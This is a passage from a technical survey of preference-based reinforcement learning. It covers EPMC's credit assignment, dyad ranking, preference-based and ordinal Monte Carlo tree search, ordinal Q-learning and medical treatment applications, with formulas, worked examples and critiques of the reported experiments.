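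The objection to −60 doesn't apply to that reward, because the sizes of the numbers don't change the best policy, as with the penalty for dropping the pendulum. But the sizes still affected learning. When Xu and colleagues varied them between 1 and 100, the best combination depended on the random seed. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of comparisons, because the methods below PBPI used a different learning algorithm for the policy.

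Only about a fifth of the 10,000 pairs in each training round had a winner. When Xu and colleagues discarded the other, incomparable pairs, as PBPI does, survival was poor and the reward model predicted strong preferences between courses with the same outcome. Survival rose above 30% when they trained the model to give each course in an incomparable pair a 50% chance of winning.

This is reasonable for a goal based only on survival, since two survivals are equally good. Xu and colleagues also tested a goal with separate criteria for peak toxicity and final tumour size, much like the 2012 rule. For that goal, the same training method treats courses that cannot be compared as equally good. The learned reward again gave the highest survival, but one of the two side effects was higher than with other methods.

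### Later treatment studies

Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy kept several reward functions and developed an algorithm that finds every action that isn't dominated, which avoids having to choose one trade-off between outcomes. *APRIL* (2012), by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, reuses the chemotherapy task with twelve months of treatment. Its simulated expert prefers the course with the smaller sum of final tumour size and toxicity. This makes the experiment easy to repeat, but it puts both outcomes back on one scale and gives them equal weight.

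In October 2026, Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, proposed taking the weights from the patients. Each patient answers a questionnaire before each stage of treatment, and a statistical model estimates a weight w between 0 and 1 from the answers. The method then looks for the treatment rule with the highest expected value of

w · efficacy + (1 − w) · toxicity score

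where a higher toxicity score means fewer side effects. With w = 0.75, efficacy counts three times as much as avoiding side effects. The weight can change between stages. A student with epilepsy, for instance, might accept a higher risk of seizures in return for a clear head, then decide differently after moving to a suburb where driving is necessary. Zhong and Wang tested the method only in simulations. It still needs a number for the trade-off, but the number is no longer the same for everyone, and the programmer doesn't choose it.

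In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) used records of 25,370 intensive-care stays. They used a language model to rate the course of each illness from 1 to 5, based on the discharge summaries. They turned the ratings into comparisons between patients, learned a reward function from them, and used it to train a policy for giving fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. On the recorded data, the policy was associated with faster recovery from shock and more days without organ support, while mortality was about the same as with rewards based on outcomes.

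The ratings also rank deaths, which the 2012 rule does not. A rapid and possibly avoidable decline gets a 1, and a long illness that resisted treatment gets a 2. Training gives more weight to pairs whose ratings are further apart, so it uses the size of the gap between ratings as well as their order. Unlike paired rollouts, the two cases in each comparison come from different patients, who may have been unequally ill to begin with.

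## Drawing preferences from every step of a trajectory

PBPI compares two rollouts that start in the same state with different actions, and it learns only about those two actions. In a 60-step rollout of the pendulum, the controller makes another 59 decisions, and the comparison yields no training data about them. In 2013 Wirth and Fürnkranz published two ways of using these later steps. *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for Learning from Preference-based Feedback* estimates the probability that a particular step was responsible for the outcome. *EPMC* estimates how much better one action was than another. In his thesis, Wirth put both into a single algorithm, which he also called EPMC, and tested them side by side.

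### What a preference leaves out

Suppose the pendulum stays up for 60 steps in one run and 45 steps in another, and each step earns one point. A learner with numerical rewards receives 105 separate points. A learner with preferences receives one judgement, that the first run was better. Wirth distinguishes three losses:

- *Aggregation*: the judgement applies to the whole run, so the learner doesn't know which steps were good.
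- *Binarisation*: the learner doesn't know how much better the first run was.
- *Relativisation*: the learner doesn't know whether either run was any good, and can evaluate a run only by comparing it with another.

Aggregation makes it hard to tell which actions in a sequence were responsible for its outcome, a problem called *temporal credit assignment*. Wirth focused on this problem and also measured the effect of binarisation.

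Learning from later steps is routine when there are rewards. Monte Carlo methods estimate the value of a state by averaging the returns of sampled runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes first-visit Monte Carlo, which averages the returns that follow the first visit to a state in each run, from every-visit Monte Carlo, which averages the returns that follow every visit. *Is Monte Carlo Tree Search Just Every-Visit Monte Carlo Control?* (2026) points out that in the every-visit version, a single run provides data on all the state-action pairs along it. The return from step 20, for example, is the sum of the rewards from step 20 onward.

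Wirth describes PBPI as a first-visit method and his own as its every-visit counterpart. The names are slightly misleading, because an ordinary first-visit method also learns about states in the middle of a run. PBPI cannot, since a preference between two whole runs doesn't imply a preference between their second halves. The preferred run may have had better opening moves but bad later ones.

### Learning from shared states

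A preference can provide information about two actions in a later state only if both runs pass through that state and take different actions there. For example:

| Step | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | state A, push right | state A, no push |
| 2 | state B, push left | state C, push right |
| 3 | state D, push right | state D, push left |
| Outcome | falls after 60 steps | falls after 45 steps |

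PBPI would record "push right ≻ no push" for state A from this comparison. The runs also share state D, where the first run pushed right and the second pushed left. The decision at A, the decision at D, or both may have caused the difference in outcome.

The probabilistic method treats this as a question about *decisive* states, the shared states in which the preferred run took the better action. It rests on these assumptions:

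1. The reason for the preference lies in the shared states. For this to hold, the program must act optimally in all the others.
2. If p of the K shared states favour a run, that run is preferred with probability p/K.
3. Before the judgement, each shared state is equally likely to favour either run, independently of the others, and each run is equally likely to be preferred.

With two shared states, the first run could have taken the better action in neither, one or both. The probabilities of these cases before the judgement are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. By the second assumption, the chances of the first run being preferred are then 0, 1/2 and 1. Once the program knows that the first run was preferred, Bayes' theorem rules out the first case and gives the other two a probability of 1/2 each. The probability that state D is decisive is therefore

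1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 1 = 0.75

and the same goes for state A. For K shared states, the sum over all possible values of p is

Σ (p/K)² · C(K, p) / 2^(K−1) = (K + 1) / (2K)

where C(K, p) is the number of ways to choose p states out of K. One factor p/K comes from the second assumption, and the other is the chance that a given shared state is among the p decisive ones.

| Shared states | Probability that the preferred run's action is better |
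|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.505 |

A probability of 0.5 would mean that the program had learned nothing about the two actions. The formula gives each of the K shared states an excess of 1/(2K) over 0.5, no matter when the state occurred, so each preference provides a total credit of 1/2. Long runs with many states in common produce many estimates, all close to 0.5.

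The second assumption is hard to defend for the pendulum. If two runs share ten states and differ only in that one includes the push that topples the pendulum, the other run will almost always win, but the assumption gives it a 10% chance. Assigning equal probabilities to all the states beforehand is also a simplification. Wirth would have preferred to use the probabilities observed so far but found this too slow and numerically unstable.

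To choose an action, the program has to combine the pairwise probabilities for a state into one number per action. PBPI adds up votes. Wirth instead used a formula that Price and colleagues proposed in 1994, an example of what statisticians call *pairwise coupling*:

Pr(a) = 1 / [ Σ 1/Pr(a ≻ b) − (k − 2) ]

The sum runs over all the other actions b, and k is the number of actions. Suppose that a push to the right beats a push to the left with probability 0.75 and no push with probability 0.6, while the other two are evenly matched. The formula gives the push to the right 1/(1.33 + 1.67 − 1) = 0.5, no push 0.29 and the push to the left 0.2. Estimated probabilities are rarely perfectly consistent, so the results may not add up to exactly 1. The numbers for the weaker actions matter because the program also uses them to set how often it tries each action.

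### Estimating how much better

The second method starts from the idea that the person giving the judgements has a numerical return in mind, even if nobody can state it. If run 1 is preferred, its return R_1 is x times the return R_2 of the other run. When all rewards are positive, x is greater than 1. For the two actions a and b at the start, the program stores the relative advantage

Q_rel(a, b) = Q(a)/Q(b) − 1

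which a single pair of runs estimates as x − 1. An x of 1.2 would make a worth 20% more than b.

This still covers only the first step. To say anything about later ones, the program has to know how much of each run's return came after the shared state. Wirth and Fürnkranz make a *low-variance assumption*, that every step in a run earns about the same reward. The share of the return still to come then depends only on the number of steps:

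remaining share = (1 − γ^(m+1)) / (1 − γ^(L+1))

where L is the length of the run and m is the number of steps left. The ratio of the two remaining returns is

y = x · (remaining share of run 1) / (remaining share of run 2)

and the program uses y − 1 as the relative advantage of the action that run 1 took in the shared state.

With a discount factor of 0.98, if the earlier runs of 60 and 45 steps both pass through a shared state after 10 steps, about 91% of the first run's return and 85% of the second's are still to come, so y = 1.06x. If they meet after 30 steps, the shares are 66% and 46%, and y = 1.44x. The estimated advantage is larger in the later state, which makes sense because one run has 30 steps left and the other only 15.

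The preference is not enough to determine x. In his thesis, Wirth deliberately underestimates it by setting it to 1, to stand for "at least slightly better". But if x is exactly 1, the estimated advantage in the start state is 0, because both remaining shares are 100% there and y is also 1. The program would then learn nothing about the two actions that PBPI learns about, and would learn only from shared states further along. A value slightly above 1 would avoid this.

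In the example, where every step earns one point, the true x is about 1.18. Setting it to 1 makes both the better action's advantage and the worse action's disadvantage too small. Wirth stores the two directions separately and averages them, so one error partly offsets the other. An action's score is its average relative advantage over all the other actions in the state.

Sometimes the formula contradicts the preference. Suppose the longer run enters a state with 10 steps left, and the shorter run entered the same state early on, with 40 steps left. Then y is about 0.3, which favours the action in the run that lost. Wirth discards such values as probable estimation errors. In this case, though, the estimate favours the action that did better, because the losing run lasted longer after that state. The probabilistic method would not detect the conflict and would credit the action in the winning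 run.

For tasks that penalise every step, such as getting the car out of the valley, the better run has the smaller penalty. In these tasks, x is below 1, and the program discards values of y above 1.

This method treats each judgement as a comparison of two hidden numbers, so it can't represent two treatments that a doctor considers incomparable, which the 2012 framework was partly meant to do. The probabilistic method doesn't need a hidden return, but it also learns only from pairs with a winner.

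### Making runs cross

Two independent runs may have few states in common. EPMC therefore steers its rollouts so that they meet and then take different actions. One round goes like this:

1. Choose one start state.
2. Run n rollouts from it. In the first, choose every action with the exploration rule described below. In the others, follow the current policy, but switch to the exploration rule in any state that an earlier rollout of this round has visited.
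3. Get a preference for every pair of rollouts, which makes n(n − 1)/2 preferences.
4. Turn each preference into estimates for the shared states, using either method.
5. Move the stored values some way towards the new estimates.

The program is assumed to act optimally outside the shared states, but the optimal policy is unknown, so the program follows the current policy there as a substitute. Early in training, when that policy is poor, a run may well lose because of a mistake in a state that the other run never visited. EPMC would then attribute the loss to the shared states instead.

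The exploration rule adapts EXP3, an algorithm for *bandit problems*, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payoffs. Wirth chose a version designed for payoffs that can change in any way at all, because it makes few assumptions and never stops exploring. In a state with k actions, it picks action a with probability

η/k + (1 − η) · exp(η·G(a)/k) / Σ exp(η·G(b)/k)

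where the sum runs over all k actions. G(a) is a running total of the action's scores, each divided by the probability of choosing the action at the time. The division keeps an action from falling behind just because the program seldom tries it. The parameter η lies between 0 and 1 and guarantees each action a minimum probability. With three actions, η = 0.35 and totals of 10, 5 and 0, the probabilities are about 46%, 31% and 22%. However low an action's total falls, its probability stays above 11.6%. At η = 1 the choice is completely random.

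The fifth step replaces PBPI's habit of starting again from an empty training set. For each state and pair of actions, EPMC computes

new value = (1 − α) · old value + α · new estimate

With α = 0.1, the old value still has a weight of about 35% after ten updates. Some of the retained information comes from rollouts with outdated policies, but its influence fades. The gradual update also serves the same purpose as PBPI's significance test. EPMC lets a single preference change the stored values, even if the better run was just lucky, and relies on later updates to correct any errors.

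Unlike PBPI, EPMC doesn't need a simulator that can start in any state. It only needs to repeat runs from the same starting state, because it learns about other states as the runs pass through them. EPMC would therefore work with a robot that someone can put back in its starting position, whereas PBPI would also have to start the robot in other states, such as halfway through a fall.

### How many preferences it takes

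Wirth tested both methods on the pendulum, the mountain car and the *acrobot*, a two-part arm that must swing up using only a motor at its middle joint. Each task had three actions. A program supplied the preferences by comparing discounted returns, with a discount factor of 0.98. Wirth tried 1,000 combinations of settings and reported medians and quartiles over 100 trials.

He varied the number of rollouts per round from 2 to 10, which gives between 1 and 45 preferences. These were the smallest numbers of preferences per round with which each method learned reliably:

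| Task | Probabilistic method | Numeric method |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 15 | 1 |
| Mountain car | 1 | 1 |
| Acrobot | 45 | 1 |

The numeric method was also much better overall on the pendulum and the acrobot. The two methods were close on the mountain car, where the probabilistic method was slightly faster but the numeric method ended with a slightly better policy. The length of the runs may explain the probabilistic method's trouble with the acrobot. If two runs share 100 states, each estimated probability differs from 0.5 by only 0.005.

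For a fixed total of preferences, collecting as few per round as the method allowed usually worked best, because a preference between two runs of an improved policy was more informative than another preference between runs of the old one.

The benchmarks suit the numeric method very well because every step has the same reward in all three, which makes the low-variance assumption exactly true. The length of a run therefore determines its return, and anyone who knew this and knew whether long or short runs were better could rank all the runs without asking an expert. The numeric method's lead shows the value of a correct assumption about the rewards, and its size would not carry over to a task where the assumption fails.

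PBPI requires far more preferences per round than EPMC. With k sample states, three actions and n rollouts per action, it makes 3kn comparisons. The smallest setting in the 2012 experiments, with ten states and ten rollouts, takes 300 comparisons, and the largest would take 120,000. According to Wirth, EPMC had finished learning the pendulum and the mountain car with about as many preferences as PBPI needs for a single round. He therefore left PBPI out of his graphs.

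This is strong evidence that EPMC needs fewer preferences than PBPI, but it isn't a measurement. A single round can improve a policy a lot, since API needed only one or two to learn the pendulum. The figure of 300 also counts each pair of rollouts as a separate request to an expert, although PBPI made no such requests on the pendulum in 2012. Nobody had tried to reduce the number of preferences PBPI needs, either. A version that compared two random actions per state, as in the partial evaluation experiments, would need 100 preferences per round with the same numbers of states and rollouts.

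The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of credit assignment, so it doesn't establish Wirth's plausible conclusion that credit assignment is essential for learning quickly from preferences. EPMC also differs from PBPI in its exploration rule and its gradual updates, and either could reduce the number of preferences needed without any learning from later states. An obvious control would have been EPMC with updates only in the start state.

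Results depended heavily on the exploration parameter η. The numeric method did best with η at about 0.35 on the pendulum and the mountain car and about 0.6 on the acrobot. Extreme values hurt it, especially in its less successful trials. On the mountain car, η had little effect on the probabilistic method. On the pendulum, with one preference per round, only its most successful trials had converged after 600 preferences, with η at about 0.7.

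Finding such settings would take 300,000 preferences if each of the 1,000 combinations received only 300. That is feasible only because a program supplied the judgements. In a description of the project for Darmstadt's Lichtenberg computing cluster, Fürnkranz and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms usually have many parameters to tune, and mention plans for a faster way to tune them.

### The comparison with numerical rewards

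To measure how learning from preferences instead of rewards affects performance, Wirth and Fürnkranz compared EPMC with SARSA(λ), a standard method that updates Q-values using the reward for every step. The parameter λ controls how strongly a reward affects the values of earlier steps. In 2013 they reported that EPMC learned somewhat more slowly but found policies "almost as good or better".

The thesis results are less favourable. With ten rollouts per round, which give 45 preferences, both EPMC methods did clearly worse than SARSA on the pendulum for the same number of runs. They trailed it by less on the acrobot and only slightly on the mountain car.

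Tuning may explain part of the change. Wirth first tried 625 combinations of settings for SARSA, and none of them beat EPMC on the mountain car. He then tried another 625 and found one that did. He reasonably takes this as a sign that SARSA can be harder to tune, but it also means that which method did better on this task depended on how long he searched. The gap on the pendulum was too large to raise the same doubt.

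Wirth also gave the numeric method the true ratio x for each pair of runs instead of the assumed value. This removes the loss from binarisation but leaves the other two. Results improved slightly on all three tasks. He concluded that numerical rewards probably have an advantage because they give feedback on every state-action pair, whereas EPMC gets feedback only where runs overlap.

The small effect of the true ratio is a little surprising, since wins and averages can favour different actions. The three benchmarks probably contain few choices where this happens. Better actions in these benchmarks tend to win both more often and by larger margins, and the run lengths already give the numeric method a rough measure of the differences. Tasks with rare, large payoffs could give a different result.

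### When steps are worth different amounts

Wirth tested the low-variance assumption on a 5 × 5 grid, where the program had to get from the top left corner to the bottom right. He drew the penalty for each step from a normal distribution and measured how much worse EPMC's policy was than the best one SARSA found. In the table, "graded" means that the program also received the true ratio x:

| Mean penalty | Standard deviation | Deviation relative to mean | Loss, preferences only | Loss, graded |
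|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 1 | 2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| −50 | 2 | 4% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| −50 | 5 | 10% | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| −10 | 1 | 10% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| −50 | 10 | 20% | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| −10 | 2 | 20% | 10.2% | 9.5% |
| −50 | 16.66 | 33% | 17.1% | 11.5% |
| −10 | 3.33 | 33% | 16.4% | 11.7% |

The loss depends mainly on the standard deviation of the rewards as a percentage of their mean. It grows steadily with that percentage, and is roughly half of it from 10% upwards. Graded feedback also becomes more useful as the rewards vary more, and removes about 30% of the loss in the last two rows. Binarisation is therefore a minor problem only when the steps are worth similar amounts.

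Many tasks violate the assumption much more than the last rows, which Wirth describes as extreme violations. He counts games with a single reward at the end as meeting the assumption, because almost all their rewards are equal, at 0. But in a 60-move game with one point for a win, the standard deviation of the winner's rewards is more than seven times their mean. The formula would spread the point evenly over the moves and treat half of it as earned by the middle of the game, when all of it is still to be won. None of the experiments includes such a game.

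### The price of a table

EPMC stores its values in a table with one entry for each state and ordered pair of actions. It has no ranker to generalise from one state to similar ones. Wirth chose a table because a neural network's ability to generalise could have hidden the effect of credit assignment. In their 2013 survey, Wirth and Fürnkranz write that EPMC and PBPI are "not directly comparable", since PBPI describes states by their features and EPMC only looks them up.

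A table requires a finite number of states, so the program has to divide angles and speeds into intervals. Dividing each of the pendulum's two variables into 20 intervals gives 400 states and, with three actions, 2,400 entries. The acrobot has two angles and two speeds, so the same division gives 160,000 states and 960,000 entries. Wider intervals keep the table small, but they can put a pendulum that is still recoverable in the same state as one that is about to fall.

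The width of the intervals also determines how often two runs reach the same state. If the intervals are very narrow, two runs will rarely share a state after the first, and EPMC learns little more from a preference than PBPI does. Wirth considered comparing similar states as well as identical ones, but this would require designing a measure of distance between states for each task.

Large action sets cause a similar difficulty. With 17 pushes instead of three, each state has 272 ordered pairs of actions, and every shared state provides a preference for at most one pair and its reverse. Wirth's experiments with EPMC used at most three actions, whereas PBPI had worked with 17.

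## Larger action sets and tree search

PBPI's pairwise classifiers and EPMC's table both treat actions as unrelated labels, so neither can apply what it learns about one push to a slightly stronger one. Researchers in Paderborn addressed this by describing actions with features. Others in Darmstadt used comparisons in tree search, which looks several moves ahead before choosing one.

### Describing actions by features

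Dirk Schäfer and Eyke Hüllermeier developed *dyad ranking* at Paderborn. It ranks pairs of feature vectors. In reinforcement learning, one vector describes the state and the other describes the action, for example by the force of a push. Their paper *Dyad Ranking Using Plackett-Luce Models Based on Joint Feature Representations* (2018) presents two dyad ranking models. Schäfer's doctoral thesis, *Dyad Ranking with Generalized Plackett-Luce Models* (2018), replaces PBPI's label ranker with dyad ranking.

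The simpler model gives each pair of a state x and an action y a positive score:

v(x, y) = exp(Σ w_ij · x_i · y_j)

The sum runs over all combinations of a state feature x_i and an action feature y_j, and each combination has one learned weight w_ij. The Plackett-Luce model turns the scores into probabilities of rankings by filling the places from the top. The chance that a remaining action takes the next place is proportional to its score. If three actions have scores of 6, 3 and 1, the first comes top with probability 6/10, and the second then beats the third with probability 3/4, so the ranking 1, 2, 3 has probability 0.45. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded rankings as probable as possible. This is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

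The number of weights no longer depends on the number of actions. If force is the only action feature, the dyad model for the pendulum needs three weights for any number of pushes, whereas LPC needs 408 for 17 pushes. An action's score also doesn't depend on which other actions are available, so adding a poor action cannot reverse the order of two good ones, which can happen with LPC's voting.

But with three weights, the model can produce very few rankings, because the exponent is the force multiplied by a number that depends only on the state. If that number is positive, the model ranks the pushes from full right to full left, and if it is negative, the order is reversed, so a gentle push can never come first. Adding the square of the force as a second feature would make that possible. Schäfer and Hüllermeier's other model uses a neural network, which can learn such relationships without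 the added feature.

### Results with few comparisons

Schäfer compared dyad ranking with LPC on the pendulum and the mountain car, with 17 actions each. In each sample state, the program tried either all 17 actions or only two or three chosen at random. The methods did about equally well when it tried all 17, though LPC was slightly ahead. Dyad ranking did better on both tasks when it tried only two or three.

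The number of examples explains much of this. On the pendulum, Schäfer compared two actions in each of 100 sample states, which gave at most 100 preferences. LPC had to train 136 classifiers on them, so at least 36 got no examples. The dyad ranker could use every preference to adjust the same few weights. The comparisons were also easier than in the 2012 experiment, where the noise was larger than the difference between neighbouring pushes. Here, neighbouring pushes differed by 1.25 newtons and the noise was at most 0.2 newtons.

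Schäfer reports these results as curves, but another experiment in the thesis gives exact figures. The task was to rank 72 versions of a genetic algorithm by how well they solve a given travelling salesman problem, that is, find a short route through a set of cities. The table shows the agreement between predicted and true rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones:

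| Training problems | Average number of algorithms ranked per problem | Dyad ranking | LPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 120 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 120 | 30 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Features are very valuable when comparisons are scarce, but LPC catches up when there are enough of them.

### Actions absent from training

A model that represents actions by their features can also rank new actions. Schäfer trained a policy for the mountain car and then changed the available throttle settings. One new set had weaker or missing settings, as if the motor had partly failed, and another had additional, stronger ones. The car got out of the valley with both sets.

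This is weak evidence, because Schäfer shows only one run with each set, always from the same starting state. The test may also have been easy. If throttle was the only action feature, the policy simply chose the strongest setting available in one direction or the other.

The genetic algorithms provide better evidence. Schäfer left one algorithm out of the training data and predicted its place among the 72. For the first algorithm on the list, the prediction was off by an average of 5.65 places, whether or not the training data included it. For the twelfth, the error rose only from 6.5 to 6.8 places when it was left out. But this task has no sequence of decisions, so it doesn't test whether a policy would still work after many steps with unfamiliar actions.

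Schäfer also trained the neural network to repair damaged pictures by applying a series of image operations. The error fell over nine rounds of training. But the network received each operation only as a label, so it had no features it could use to generalise to new operations.

Dyad ranking also used rankings to guide exploration, which Fürnkranz and colleagues had only proposed in 2012. The program can choose each action with the probability that the model assigns to its ranking first, and Schäfer used a version of this rule for the pictures. On the pendulum, skipping rollouts when the model was confident appeared to save computation. The method still needs a resettable simulator, and someone has to find informative features for the actions.

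### Comparing branches of a search tree

PBPI trains a policy that covers every state. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which Go programs such as AlphaGo use, instead plans from the current state and searches again before the next move. It builds a tree in which the nodes are states and the branches are actions. One iteration goes like this:

1. Follow promising actions down the tree to a state with an untried action.
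2. Take that action and add the new state to the tree.
3. Run a rollout from there, usually with random moves, until the game ends or the rollout reaches a length limit.
4. Add the result to the records of all the actions on the path.

In step 1, the standard rule chooses the action with the highest value of

average result + 2C · √(2 · ln n / n_a)

where n is the number of visits to the state, n_a is the number of times the program has tried action a there, and C controls exploration. The second term is large for actions with few trials. The first is an average, so MCTS needs numerical results, just as API does.

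Joppen, Wirth and Fürnkranz (2018), in *Preference-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search*, replaced this rule with one for *dueling bandits*. These are bandit problems in which the player tries two machines at a time and learns only which did better. For actions i and j, the program records the number of wins w_ij of i over j and computes an optimistic win rate:

u_ij = w_ij / (w_ij + w_ji) + √(α · ln t / (w_ij + w_ji))

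Here t is the number of comparisons made in that state so far, and α controls exploration. The program first picks an action whose optimistic win rate is at least 0.5 against every other action. It then picks the opponent with the highest optimistic win rate against that action.

Suppose there are only two actions, α is 0.5, and the weaker action wins 40% of the time. After 10 comparisons, its optimistic win rate is 0.74, so it could still be the better one. After 100 comparisons it is 0.55, and after 1,000 it is 0.46, which rules it out as the first choice.

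### Why the branches limit depth

A comparison requires two results, so the search has to follow two actions from each state it reaches, and the number of runs doubles with each additional level. An iteration through ten levels of the tree takes 2⁹ = 512 runs, and one through 20 levels takes 524,288, whereas ordinary MCTS makes one run per iteration at any depth. With rollouts of five moves, 512 runs take 2,560 simulated moves for the rollouts alone and provide only one new comparison at the top of the tree.

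Each state gets only one comparison per iteration because each state passes just the better of its two results upwards. Passing up all the results would give the upper states too many comparisons from a single iteration. The search grows more slowly when the rule picks the same action twice, which can happen once the best action is clear. The search then follows a single branch from that state but gets no comparison there.

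Joppen and colleagues tested the method on the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3 × 3 grid to put them in order. If a rollout reached its length limit, a formula estimated how far the tiles were from the solution. Ordinary MCTS received this estimate, while the preference-based version received only a ranking of two positions by their estimates. Each method had 100 moves to solve the puzzle. The researchers tried 40 combinations of settings with budgets from 100 to 5 million simulated moves per decision, and ran each combination 100 times.

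With up to about 1,000 simulated moves per decision, both methods lost most games, and ordinary MCTS did somewhat better. Above that, the preference-based version usually won slightly more often when both had their best settings. It was also less sensitive to the settings, since a combination in the top fifth was nearly as good as the best one, whereas the gap was considerable for ordinary MCTS. With poor settings and many simulated moves, however, the preference-based version improved more slowly, which Joppen and colleagues attribute to the growing number of branches.

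The slight lead could be due to chance, since a win rate from 100 games can easily be off by five percentage points. The puzzle also suits the rule of passing the better result up the tree, because its moves are deterministic and the program can repeat any good sequence it finds. In a game of chance, the better of two results may just have been lucky, so the rule would make risky branches look too good.

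### Putting outcomes on an ordered scale

Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, avoid the double branches by assuming that every outcome falls on one ordered scale. The program can then store each result and compare it with earlier results of the other actions, so one run per iteration is enough. With ten actions, the ordinal version has a first estimate for all of them after ten runs, while the preference-based search needs 45 iterations to compare every pair once.

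Ordinal MCTS replaces the average result in the selection rule with a Borda score, the action's estimated probability of beating a randomly chosen other action, with ties counting as half. It cannot handle incomparable outcomes, so the chemotherapy rule from the 2012 paper would not fit. Like PBPI's win counting, the Borda score can favour an action other than the one with the highest average.

Joppen and Fürnkranz consider that an advantage in some games. In a platform game, jumping over a gap usually brings progress but sometimes kills the player. A few deaths can lower the average so much that ordinary MCTS makes the player stand still.

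They compared the methods on seven video games with four budgets, which makes 28 settings, and tuned each method separately for every setting. Ordinal MCTS had an average rank of 1.9 among six programs, ahead of ordinary MCTS at 3.1 and preference-based MCTS at 4.3. All three won every game of Surround and Aliens. Their win rates in the other games, with the smallest and largest budgets of simulated moves, were:

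| Game | Budget | Ordinary | Preference-based | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaws | 250 | 85% | 37.5% | 85% |
| Jaws | 10,000 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Chase | 250 | 32.5% | 17.5% | 40% |
| Chase | 10,000 | 80% | 67.5% | 87.5% |
| Boulderchase | 250 | 40% | 17.5% | 40% |
| Boulderchase | 10,000 | 75% | 82.5% | 62.5% |
| Whackamole | 250 | 100% | 65% | 97.5% |
| Whackamole | 10,000 | 100% | 97.5% | 100% |
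| Zelda | 250 | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| Zelda | 10,000 | 87.5% | 90% | 97.5% |

The preference-based search did worst with the small budget, as one would expect if the branches use it up. With 10,000 simulated moves, it won more often than ordinary MCTS in two games.

Ordinal MCTS ranked better than ordinary MCTS, but it was hardly more likely to win. Across all 28 settings, ordinal MCTS had the higher win rate in seven and ordinary MCTS in six, and they tied in 15. Ordinal MCTS had the higher game score in all 15 ties, which accounts for much of its better rank.

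Ignoring distances can also be dangerous. In a longer version of the paper, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2021) concede that their rule would accept a treatment that kills 49% of patients if it helped the rest. So they add a version that first compares actions only by deaths, discards those that seem significantly worse, and then compares the remaining actions on the full scale.

One test of the new version was a choice between four treatments. One treatment cured 80% of patients and killed 20%, another cured 20% and killed 80%, and the other two were safe but brought at most a small improvement. Over 500 patients, the new version caused as few as 2.4 deaths on average, with an average wellbeing of 0.70 out of 1. The plain ordinal rule reached 0.78 but caused 84 deaths. The new version needs no exchange rate between deaths and wellbeing, but any difference in deaths that it can detect outweighs every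 possible gain in wellbeing.

### Ordinal rewards without a simulator

Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning*, use the same score in Q-learning, which learns from ordinary experience and needs neither a search tree nor a resettable simulator. Instead of one Q-value, the program stores a list D(s, a) with an entry for each level of reward. After every step, it updates the list:

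D(s, a) ← D(s, a) + η · [e + γ · D(s′, a′) − D(s, a)]

Here η is the learning rate, e is a list with a 1 for the reward level just received and 0 elsewhere, and a′ is the best action in the next state s′. The program divides the entries by their total to get the share of each reward level, then computes the Borda scores from these shares.

This no longer compares whole runs. The score is the chance that a reward drawn from one action's future beats a reward drawn from the other's. Suppose falling is the lowest level, every other step is one level higher, and the discount factor is 0.9. If one action leads to a fall after 10 steps and another after 50, falling has a share of about 5.1% in the first future and 0.05% in the second. The second action then scores only about 0.525, although its run is always longer. The discount factor affects these shares, so numbers still influence the choice.

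Zap and colleagues tested ordinal Q-learning on a version of the pendulum task and on the acrobot. It learned the pendulum task faster than standard Q-learning. On the acrobot it was slower at first, but both algorithms won about 30% of runs after 10,000 attempts. With neural networks, both won nearly 100% of acrobot runs after 1,000 attempts.

The researchers then subtracted the lowest numerical reward from each one and divided the results by 100. This keeps the rewards in the same order, so the ordinal learner was unaffected, but the standard network's win rate on the acrobot fell to about 60%. Rescaling the rewards before training might also help, so the test doesn't show that an ordinal scale is the only remedy.

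The ordinal network took about twice as long to train on the acrobot. It uses a separate network for each action, which avoids LPC's quadratic growth but again treats the actions as unrelated. The tasks had at most three actions, so they didn't test large action sets.

The Darmstadt group also worked on games with many different scores. *Ordinal Bucketing for Game Trees using Dynamic Quantile Approximation* (2019) proposes grouping the scores separately at each state in the tree, with finer groups where the search has collected many results. Joppen's dissertation, *Ein ordinales Agentenframework* (2022), continued the work on ordinal agents.

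Hüllermeier returned to the Plackett-Luce model in *Single Player Monte-Carlo Tree Search Based on the Plackett-Luce Model* (Mohr, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2021), which uses it to estimate which next step is most promising when searching for the best-scoring path to a goal. The method matched and often beat the best existing ones, but it was tested on problems where every path has a numerical score.

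## Why learned utility functions replaced action ranking

Most researchers who used preferences in reinforcement learning did not rank actions. They learned a *utility function*, which gives a number to a state, an action or a trajectory, and then looked for a policy with a high utility. In his thesis, Wirth sorts the methods published by 2017 according to what they learn:

| What the method learns | Entries | How the preferences lead to a policy |
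|---|---|---|
| A policy | 2 | They select among whole policies, for example by racing them against each other |
| A preference model | 2 | The model predicts which of two actions is better, and the policy takes the action with the most votes |
| A utility function | 11 | The function scores outcomes, and a planner or learning algorithm looks for high scores |

PBPI and EPMC are the two entries in the middle row. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists the same fifteen entries. The two counts are not independent, because Wirth based his chapter partly on the survey.

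Utility functions and PBPI were both available from the start. Two of the utility-function entries in the bottom row begin with papers from 2010 and 2011. But the middle row contains only work from Darmstadt and Marburg, none of it later than 2013. The bottom row has nine different first authors, including Wirth.

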